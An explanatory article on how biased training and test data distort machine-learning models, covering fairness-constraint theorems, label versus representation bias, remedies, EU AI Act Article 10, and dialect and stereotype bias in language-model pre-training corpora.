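Hiding group membership from a model only works if the features predict the outcome in the same way in both groups. If a symptom points to a heart attack in men but not in women, a model that can't tell men from women will get some cases wrong. Blum and Stangl allow for such differences by letting each group have its own best rule. They point out that if one rule suited everyone, a developer could learn it from the majority's accurate records.

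### When a fairness constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness requirement can correct both biases, even though developers can check it only against the biased data. The requirement, called equal opportunity, is that a model must have the same true positive rate in every group. In lending, the true positive rate is the model's acceptance rate among people who would repay.

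The best rule still meets this requirement after the data become biased. Suppose half of the minority's applicants are promising. Then 200 of every 300 repayers in the group are promising, so the best rule has a true positive rate of 67%. If clerks mislabel half of the repayers at random, the data contain 150 recorded repayers, of whom 100 are promising, and the rate is still 67%.

Rejecting the whole minority would now force the model to reject the whole majority too, because the minority's true positive rate would be zero. With the 750 promising applicants above, rejecting the minority's 150 avoids 50 apparent errors, but rejecting the majority's 600 adds 200. The algorithm therefore makes fewer apparent errors by keeping the best rule for both groups.

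For the general case, let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of its repayers and defaulters that stay in the data. The algorithm recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The upper condition ensures that rejecting everyone in both groups would cause more recorded errors than the best rule, and the lower condition ensures the same for accepting everyone. When η is 1/3 and mislabelling is the only bias, both conditions reduce to ν < 1/(4r). Without the fairness requirement, clerks could mislabel at most 25% of the repayers before the model failed. With it, they could mislabel up to 62.5% in a group that makes up 40% of the population, and any share below 100% in a group that makes up 25% or less.

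Sharma and Deshpande later proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's model. They also extended the result to cases where η varies from person to person but stays below a limit that is less than one half.

Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires the same false positive rate, the proportion of defaulters the model accepts, in each group. It works when repayers are missing from the data, but not when clerks mislabel them as defaulters. In that case, the best rule appears to have too many false positives because it accepts promising repayers who are listed as defaulters.

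Reweighting the group's repayers until they are as common as in the majority can correct for missing defaulters or mislabeled repayers alone, but not for both together. In Blum and Stangl's example, outcomes are perfectly predictable, and 100 of 400 people in the disadvantaged group would repay. The data omit 200 of the 300 defaulters, and clerks mislabel half of the repayers as defaulters. Of the 200 people left, 50 are recorded as repayers. The recorded repayment rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing, and half of the repayers remain mislabeled.

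### Where the recovery fails

The most important assumption in Blum and Stangl's theorem is that both groups have the same base rate, even if the records make them look unequal. If discrimination has left one group with less money, its members may repay less often, and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose η is 1/3 in both groups, but half of the majority's applicants are promising and only a fifth of the minority's. The best rule then has a true positive rate of 67% for the majority and 33% for the minority, so requiring equal rates would force the algorithm to choose a different rule. There may be moral reasons to want that, but it wouldn't correct the records, because historical bias often consists of accurate records of groups that discrimination has made unequal.

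The theorem also assumes that the biases affect repayers at random. If clerks mislabelled half of the promising repayers but none of the unpromising ones, the minority's true positive rate under the best rule would appear to be 50% instead of 67%. The best rule would then fail the fairness requirement, so the algorithm couldn't choose it.

Finally, the proof assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the result on artificial data with a model with only seven adjustable numbers. They removed some of the minority's positive cases, required equalised odds during training, and measured how often the model's predictions matched those of the best rule. The average agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, a model with no fairness requirement came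 closer to the best rule when 20% or less of the minority's positive cases were missing.

When Akpinar and colleagues gave the groups different base rates, requiring equalised odds seriously harmed the model's predictions. In one test, the best rule accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and the constrained model agreed with it on only 42% of minority members. The constrained model also did badly when the labels were biased, which is consistent with Blum and Stangl's theorem that equalised odds won't work in that case. Equal opportunity should work there, but the experiments didn't test it.

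Repeated bias is another obstacle. Sharma and Deshpande consider data that undergo the same kind of distortion several times, as might happen if each year's decisions affected the next year's records. They show that in some cases recovery becomes impossible after a limited number of rounds.

### Why a biased test set hides the error

Test labels usually contain the same bias as the training labels, and this can make a worse rule look better. Suppose there are 600 minority applicants, half of them promising. Two-thirds of the promising applicants and one-third of the others repaid, but clerks recorded half of the repayers in each group as defaulters. Judged by these records, a rule that rejects everyone is right about 450 applicants, while a rule that accepts only the promising ones is right about 350. With accurate records, the totals would be 300 and 400.

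| Rule | Accuracy on the recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the promising applicants | 58% | 67% |
| Reject everyone | 75% | 50% |

The worse rule scores 17 percentage points higher on the test, and a larger test set would only measure that false advantage more precisely. Comparing true positive rates would reveal the problem in this case, because a rule that rejects everyone accepts none of the 150 recorded repayers. But that check is reliable only if the mislabelling is random.

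A biased test can also make fairness seem to reduce accuracy. A developer who replaced the rule that rejects everyone with the better one would see accuracy fall from 75% to 58%, even though it had really risen from 50% to 67%. *How to be fair?* (2024) argues that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false because researchers measure both against data they assume to be biased. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that there are always ideal distributions on which a classifier can maximize both fairness and accuracy, but the real population may not match any of them. If the groups' base rates really differ, some fairness requirements will reduce true accuracy.

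Testing this on real data requires two sets of labels for the same people, one more biased than the other. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 students that has both their actual school results and other people's guesses of those results. They trained models on the guesses using a range of fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses but more accurate when tested on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results, so a developer who relied on the biased test would have picked the wrong method. The dataset is small, and Defrance and colleagues accept that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

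Other researchers add bias to the training data and leave the test data unchanged. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, did this with Blum and Stangl's two biases on datasets that included UCI Adult and COMPAS. Many standard fairness methods became much less fair and less accurate as the bias grew, although a few simple ones, including reweighting, held up well. Akpinar and colleagues found that one method seemed to improve a model when tested on biased data but hardly improved it when tested on unbiased data. They warn that testing on biased data can create a "false sense of progress". Experiments like these treat the original labels as the truth, so they don't detect any bias already in those labels, such as the bias that can arise because COMPAS records arrests rather than crimes.

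Researchers can sometimes look for biased labels without having correct ones. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, using images in which annotators have outlined an object such as a skin lesion. They train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels for the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the annotators' labels. If these differences are much more common for one group, the annotators may have outlined that group's images differently, though Parikh and colleagues caution that systematic errors in the model may also be the cause. In Blum and Stangl's example, the method would fail once clerks had mislabelled more than a quarter of the repayers. The model would then predict that everyone in the group defaults, so its predictions would match the clerks' mistakes and differ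 from the labels of the repayers they had labelled correctly.

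## When adding data helps and when the labels must change

The best-known argument for adding data comes from an audit of software that guesses gender from photographs. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type and gender, and ran them through products sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each product got the gender wrong.

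| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one public face benchmark and about 86% of another. A product could score well on both and still fail on darker-skinned women.

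The three companies in the first audit improved a great deal within about a year, so the errors were not inevitable. But the audits tested finished products without access to the training data. Microsoft announced that it had both gathered more varied photographs and improved its classifier, so we can't tell how much of the fall in its error rate came from the new data. The figures are also old, since they describe products from 2017 and 2018, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

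If a shortage of faces was the cause, collecting more made sense here. Photographs of darker-skinned women are easy to find, and there is no obvious reason why their gender labels would be less accurate than other people's.

### Removing people and changing their labels

Later experiments suggest that a shortage of records often matters much less. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and colleagues altered the training data of seven datasets. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group at random, up to the whole group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then measured the gap in true positive rates on unaltered test data. In UCI Adult, for example, this gap is the difference between the share of well-paid men and the share of well-paid women whom the model identifies as well paid.

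The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the AUC of a model trained to predict group membership from the other features.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Strength of proxies (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| UCI Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
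| Crime rates, communities not classed as White | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| US employment, people not classed as White | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Removing a fifth of the group made a statistically significant difference in one of these eight tests, while changing a fifth of its favourable labels made one in four of them. In UCI Adult, labelling a fifth of the well-paid women as low earners widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data.

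False labels did the most damage where proxies were strong, because the model could lower its predictions for the affected group alone. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, the gap stayed small partly because the model also missed more employed White people. Biased labels can therefore do harm even when the gap is small.

Ceccon and colleagues also tried leaving the disadvantaged group out after changing a fifth of its favourable labels. In six of the eight tests, the average gap was smaller without the group. They conclude that leaving a group out may sometimes be better than including it with biased labels. The evidence is thin, because results varied so much between runs. For German credit, the difference was 9 points with a standard deviation of 17. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for unmarried people (13 points, with a standard deviation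 of 6).

The test sets were "unbiased" only in the sense that they were random samples of the original datasets. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding more bias, not the effect of the bias already in those datasets.

Removing people at random is also the mildest kind of exclusion, because the remaining records are still typical of the group. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to use their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records from a disadvantaged group first to test models and then to train them.

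### Why more records help some groups and not others

Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to predict which groups benefit from a larger share of the data. They used neural networks, which turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called a latent representation. A network's last layer computes the answer from those numbers. They trained each network on a random part of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on new samples of a fixed size, varying one group's share of those samples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

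The experiments used chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, online comments and a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. On the three real-world datasets, the slope of accuracy against a group's share of the retraining sample ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group is about 14 points higher when the whole sample comes from that group than when none of it does. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the sample contained only older patients or none. The skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the sample had none of them.

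The usual explanations didn't account for these differences. Groups that were scarce in the original training data did not consistently gain more from extra records, and neither did groups on which the model had done badly. For example, fewer than a fifth of the original X-rays were of patients with medical support devices, but giving these patients a larger share of the new sample didn't reduce the model's loss on them.

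Alloula and colleagues instead propose the latent separation hypothesis, which is that a group's share of the data matters when the network represents its members differently from other people with the same label. In the coloured-digit example, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and the network represented red and green digits in much the same way. When retrained only on red digits, it also did well on green ones. But the network represented low digits differently from high ones, and its accuracy on low digits dropped sharply when the retraining sample contained few of them.

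The researchers measured separation by total variation distance. Imagine checking every possible property of the representation and finding the one whose frequency differs most between the groups. The distance is that difference, from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that don't overlap at all. Suppose it is at most ε, both among people who have the outcome and among those who don't. The theorem then compares two last layers trained on different mixes of the groups:

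|change in accuracy on the group| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, accuracy on the group can change by at most three points. The proof is short for balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. Each model's balanced accuracy on the group is within ε of its balanced accuracy on everyone, so when one model replaces another, the change for the group differs from the overall change by at most 2ε.

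For ordinary accuracy, the bound also requires the groups to have similar base rates. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, the test set is half A and half B, and the representation contains no information about the disease or the group, so ε is 0. A last layer trained only on A will predict disease for everyone, and one trained only on B will predict it for nobody. Switching the training data from A to B leaves overall accuracy at 50% but lowers accuracy on A from 90% to 10%. Alloula and colleagues avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy in their main comparison of groups.

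The theorem shows that the mix of groups matters little when separation is low, but not that the mix matters when separation is high. The evidence for the second claim is a correlation, which held across the three real-world datasets. It also held when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch, although its strength ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. In two large radiology models that other teams had built, balancing the retraining data by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

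A developer could measure separation before deciding which records to collect. This is difficult for small groups, because estimates of the distance tend to be too high when there are few records. The smallest group in the skin lesion data had only 60 images. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. A model might need more records of one particular minority even if the distance between White patients and all others is small.

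### Whether the mix of groups is decisive

These two studies conflict less than they seem to with Rolf and colleagues' finding that the composition of the data affected a group's errors more consistently than reweighting did. The effect of changing a group's share depends on how large that share already is. In UCI Adult, removing four-fifths of the women widened the gap by one percentage point, and removing the rest widened it by another twelve. Once the data included a few women, adding more made almost no difference. Rolf and colleagues also estimated that women's share had little effect in that dataset.

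The kind of group matters too. Rolf and colleagues' groups included animals and vehicles in photographs, and it makes sense for a network to represent these differently. Patients of different ages with the same lung condition may look much more alike on an X-ray.

Alloula and colleagues retrained networks that had usually been trained on data from every group already, so a group with a 0% share of the new sample had usually been in the earlier training data. When they trained networks from scratch, the loss on a group changed up to ten times as steeply with its share of the data as it did in retraining. A small effect in retraining is therefore weak evidence that a developer can leave a group out of the initial training data.

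Darker-skinned women may have been both scarce in the face products' training data and different enough in appearance from other groups that the products needed specific examples of them. That would explain the errors, but nobody has published measurements of how those products represented faces.

### Matching the remedy to the defect

Each common remedy assumes a particular defect, and developers need different information to use each one.

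| Remedy | Defect it assumes | What developers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more records of a group | Too few examples, with sound labels | Who belongs to the group and which cases are missing |
| Reweighting or resampling | The wrong mix of groups or outcomes | What the right mix is |
| Relabelling | Favourable labels withheld from one group | What share of each group should have a favourable label |
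| Detecting wrong labels | Errors that stand out from other records | Which labels they can trust |
| Changing the target | A target that differs from the goal | What the goal is and which data measure it better |

(Language models learn from text that mostly has no separate label to correct, so they need other remedies.)

To help a small group, developers have to collect data from its members specifically, which puts more of the burden on them. Suppose a city has 95,000 majority residents and 5,000 minority residents, and a hospital wants 1,000 records from each group. It needs records from about one in 95 majority residents and one in five minority residents. On average, minority residents therefore give up more time and privacy, and those whose records are collected are easier to identify if the data leak.

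Collectors can also exploit people. Google wanted face scans from more people with dark skin, and in 2019 the New York Daily News reported that its contractors had approached homeless Black people in Atlanta with $5 gift cards and sometimes hid that they were recording faces. A more accurate face scanner may not benefit the people who supplied the data, particularly if the police use it to watch their neighbourhood.

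Reweighting avoids these burdens because it uses records that already exist. It can give a small group more influence, and it can also change the balance of outcomes. Suppose an employer approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Counting each approved woman and each rejected man 1.25 times, and everyone else 0.83 times, makes both approval rates 50%. If an algorithm can't use weights, developers can duplicate and delete records instead. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a variant that duplicates or deletes borderline cases first.

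Relabelling reaches the same rates by changing the labels in the records. In a method called data massaging, a simple classifier ranks people by how likely they are to be approved. In this example, developers would change the ten highest-ranked rejected women to approved and the ten lowest-ranked approved men to rejected. Because the classifier learns its ranking from the employer's biased decisions, it selects the women who most resemble those the employer liked. These may not be the women the employer treated unfairly, and some of the men changed to rejected may have deserved approval.

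Both methods assume that the two rates should be equal. If the labels record prejudiced approvals, equal rates may be a reasonable estimate of what fair decisions would have produced. But if the labels accurately record who repaid a loan, and one group repaid less often because employers underpay its members, changing the labels makes the data false.

Changing the target requires developers to find a better measure of what they want, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced patients' costs with their chronic conditions. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible targets and compare them. Developers can do this only if someone has recorded an alternative, so a company with only its managers' ratings of job applicants has nothing to compare them with.

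### Finding labels that are wrong

Correcting labels one by one requires a way to find the wrong ones. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, looked for training records that lead a model into mistakes. For each test case that the model got wrong, they estimated how much the loss on it would change if one training record counted for slightly more:

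influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

Each ∇L lists how the loss on one record changes as the model's adjustable numbers change, and H describes the curvature of the average loss. A positive score means giving the training record more weight would make the mistake worse.

The researchers took images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9 and relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s. At one cut-off, the method flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the others. There were about 1,190 false labels among the 11,791 images, so it caught over a thousand of them and wrongly flagged around 40 correct labels. It worked less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers changed a fifth of the positive diagnoses to negative. The false labels tended to score higher, but many correct ones scored high too. The researchers suggest this is partly because they calculated H only for the last layer of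 a much larger network.

The method depends on the test labels being right. If doctors had missed the same illness in the test patients, a model that correctly detected it would appear to make mistakes. The training records that led the model to detect it would then get high scores, and a developer might delete the most accurate labels in the dataset.

Parikh and colleagues show that biased test labels can be misleading. They took photographs of faces with hand-drawn outlines and shrank the outlines on some of the women's photographs. They then trained models to draw the outlines and compared how well the models' outlines overlapped with the labels for men and for women.

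| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on the altered labels | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

As the bias grew, the true gap tripled but the measured gap fell slightly, so a developer would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

Their own check, which looks for confident predictions that differ from the labels, did reveal this bias. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the rate of suspected errors was 15% for women and about 3% for men. The check also showed that the women's outlines were too small. It became less reliable when they shrank all of the women's outlines, because the model then learned to draw small outlines for women.

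Real data are harder to interpret. In a collection of skin lesion images where the researchers had added no bias, the rate of suspected errors was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less carefully, or the lesions may be harder to see. Ceccon and colleagues had the same difficulty with a measure based on how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in each group. When they added label bias, the measure rose on nearly every dataset, though barely on COMPAS. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell such bias from a real difference between groups.

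Parikh and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. Their model learns a separate outlining style for each group during training, then applies one group's style to everybody. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, using the men's style cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. With all of them shrunk, the gap fell from 21.0 to 8.9. This approach requires at least one group to have good labels, and someone has to know which group that is. When the software chose the reference group itself, the gaps were 4.2 and 16.1 points.

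Paying experts to relabel a small random sample from each group would help with all of these methods. Developers could use the new labels to check whether the suspected errors are real, and use the relabeled sample as a trustworthy test set.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine, to look for these defects. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also account for the place and setting where people will use the system, so a developer who trains a model on patients in one country would have to consider whether it suits patients in another.

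These requirements address representation and measurement bias, but a dataset can meet them and still have historical bias. Other parts of the article are broader and require developers to examine their data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and then take appropriate measures against them. This applies especially to systems whose outputs affect their later inputs, as in predictive policing. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, so a company that used the cost of care to represent medical need would have to state that assumption.

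The article doesn't specify a minimum number of records for a group or which remedy suits which bias. A developer could respond to biased labels by collecting more labels of the same kind, which might satisfy a careless auditor but wouldn't correct the bias.

To check for bias, developers often need to know people's race or health, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, unlike sex or age. A new Article 4a, which replaces a paragraph of Article 10, allows developers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, they must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must restrict and document access, not pass the data to anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected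 the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions limit the burden on the people recorded, but they could make later checks harder. A developer who deletes data on patients' ethnicity after fixing a model can't use it to find out whether the problem has returned.

Article 4a also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to check for bias. In January 2026, when this extension was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards for it, according to the National Law Review.

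The requirements of Article 10 are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Even after 2027, a private lender could therefore keep using a credit model trained on biased records under Article 10, provided it doesn't significantly change the model's design.

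## How language models learn from unequal text

In pre-training, the first main phase, a language model learns to predict each word (or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text from the ones before it, so the text supplies both the features and the labels. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and norms. Groups that wrote little of the pre-training text suffer from representation bias. The text can also pass on old prejudices about these groups, which is historical bias, and even a perfect copy of the web would contain those prejudices.

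### Whose text is in the collection

Developers of early language models treated Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good writing. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that a fairly narrow set of people produced these sources. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were men. In an open copy of that dataset, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news organisations. Racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

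Collecting text from the whole web brings in more writers, but not evenly. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents from a 2019 copy of the web. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, C4 had about 34 from India, one from the Philippines and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because a Nigerian website, for example, may be hosted abroad.

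Speakers of other languages are even less represented in training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that the training data developers release or describe is often at least 90% English. Filters can also remove pages written in English. C4 kept only pages that language-detection software rated at least 99% likely to be English, and *AboutMe* (2024) found that common tools of this kind can miss English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, especially in Asia. Page length and topic didn't explain the difference.

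### The C4 blocklist

C4's creators also deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect and found that this filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic people, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with White people.

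Much of the deleted text wasn't obscene. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters covered medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted, including some about same-sex marriage.

The blocklist doesn't explain most of the shortage, though. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues found that African American English made up only 0.11% of C4's documents even before the blocklist, and 0.07% after it. Some of the remaining shortage comes from who publishes on the web, and some may come from C4's other rules, such as the one that deleted lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, which people often leave out in casual writing.

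All these percentages depend on a classifier that learned dialects from tweets and census data, which makes many mistakes on web pages. When three native speakers of African American English checked a sample, they found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the classifier had rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Pages like these may account for part of the 42%. But a separate tool that looks for grammatical features found every feature less often after the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist did remove real dialect.

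### Filters for quality

Other filters are meant to select good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and used it to choose web pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The rebuilt classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from urban, wealthier and more educated areas.

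Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point in an article's average score, as was an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. But these advantages tend to occur together. By Gururangan and colleagues' estimates, articles from a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than articles from a school in a fully rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000. Still, these factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

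The scores also weren't a good guide to other kinds of quality. The classifier rated unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones and tended to reject poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes.

Newer collections have the same gap. Deas and colleagues estimated how much African American English 12 pre-training collections contain.

| Collection | Documents in African American English, per million |
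|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,800 |
| Dolma | 1,200 |
| C4 | 700 |
| FineWeb | 300 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 100 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 9 |

RedPajama-v2 is relatively lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, is among the most strictly filtered datasets. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters, and most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with White Americans, particularly when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

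The dialect that survives isn't always a good example of how people speak. Some of it is rap lyrics, and some is companies imitating the dialect on social media. The native speakers judged that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to produce. That figure is rough, because they agreed only slightly about what was appropriate and not at all about what was a stereotype.

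### Removing abuse and removing people

Developers have good reason to filter training data, because some groups appear on the web largely as targets of abuse or in pornography, and a model trained on unfiltered text would learn from that. But deleting those pages also deletes mentions of the groups, so an attempt to reduce historical bias can increase representation bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups scarcer in the data.

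A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four such filters with three guardrails, which are models that check messages and answers once a system is in use. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. All three guardrails also flagged the transgender sentences more often. A list of slurs flagged them less often, because it contains no terms aimed at transgender people. Since the comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the figures don't show what share of all text about transgender people a developer would lose.

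Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences the systems disagreed on, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower. A third or fourth annotator from the groups concerned would have helped, given how much annotators' familiarity with a dialect affects their labels.

### African American English in models' output

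A model trained on little text in a dialect might write it badly. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared interviews with 272 speakers of African American English with thousands of interviews and tweets that they had three models generate. The table shows how often some features of the dialect appeared per 10,000 interview sentences.

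| Feature | Human speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" ("she be working", meaning that she usually works) | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Repeated negatives ("I don't want no trouble") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |

The models underused most features but overused some. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers. In the invented tweets, GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as real Twitter users, while Llama used it a tenth as often. Dunlap and McCoy also read a sample of the invented interviews and found many stories of absent fathers, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army, often told in an oddly cheerful tone.

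The interview results are weaker evidence than the tweets, because the prompt named the speaker's race and city but didn't ask for the dialect. A model could reasonably have answered in standard English. The cause may also be either too few examples of the dialect in the training data or post-training that taught the models to avoid grammar raters considered improper. All three models are old and fairly small.

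### How a model learns a stereotype

The stories about gangs and basketball probably have a different cause from the grammatical mistakes. A model learns a stereotype from text in which the same words keep appearing together, and researchers measure this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Here P(u) is the share of passages that contain the word u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both u and v. If the two words occurred independently, they would appear together in P(u) × P(v) of the passages, and the PMI would be 0. Each extra point means they appear together twice as often.

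Take an invented collection of a million passages. "Nurse" appears in 1,000 of them, "she" in 200,000 and "he" in 300,000.

| Word pair | Shared passages expected by chance | Actual shared passages | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" and "she" | 200 | 500 | 1.3 |
| "nurse" and "he" | 300 | 150 | −1.0 |

The difference between the two values, 2.3, measures how strongly the text links nurses with women. Collecting ten times as much text from the same sources would multiply every count by ten and leave the PMI unchanged.

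When a group rarely appears in the text, its associations can become more extreme. If a small community appears in 20 of a million passages and the word "crime" in 10,000, we would expect 0.2 passages to contain both by chance. Two news reports of one robbery would then give a PMI of 3.3. A community that appears in 20,000 passages would need 2,000 such reports to reach the same value. This is one way representation bias makes a stereotype worse, and in this case more text about the small community would help.

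Training rewards language models for learning the same patterns that PMI measures, though the models don't calculate PMI. Suppose "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time. A model that gives each word a 50% chance has an average loss of 1 bit. One that gives "she" an 80% chance and "he" a 20% chance has a loss of 0.72 bits, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80% for "she", whether that figure reflects who works as a nurse or writers' assumptions about nurses.

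The model's output can be more skewed than its training text. If "she" is the most likely next word and the software always picks the most likely word, it will write "she" every time, even if the training text sometimes uses "he".

### Word vectors from different decades

Before today's language models, researchers studied these patterns with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg et al., 2018) compared vectors trained on American text from different decades of the twentieth century. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "cruel" in the 1910s vectors, and "inhibited" and "passive" in the 1990s vectors. The vectors also tended to link women more closely with jobs in which the census recorded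 a higher share of women.

The algorithm was the same for each decade, so the changes came from the text. The two findings also show different kinds of historical bias. The links between women and jobs partly reflected real employment, which discrimination had shaped, while the link to "barbaric" reflected the writers' prejudices.

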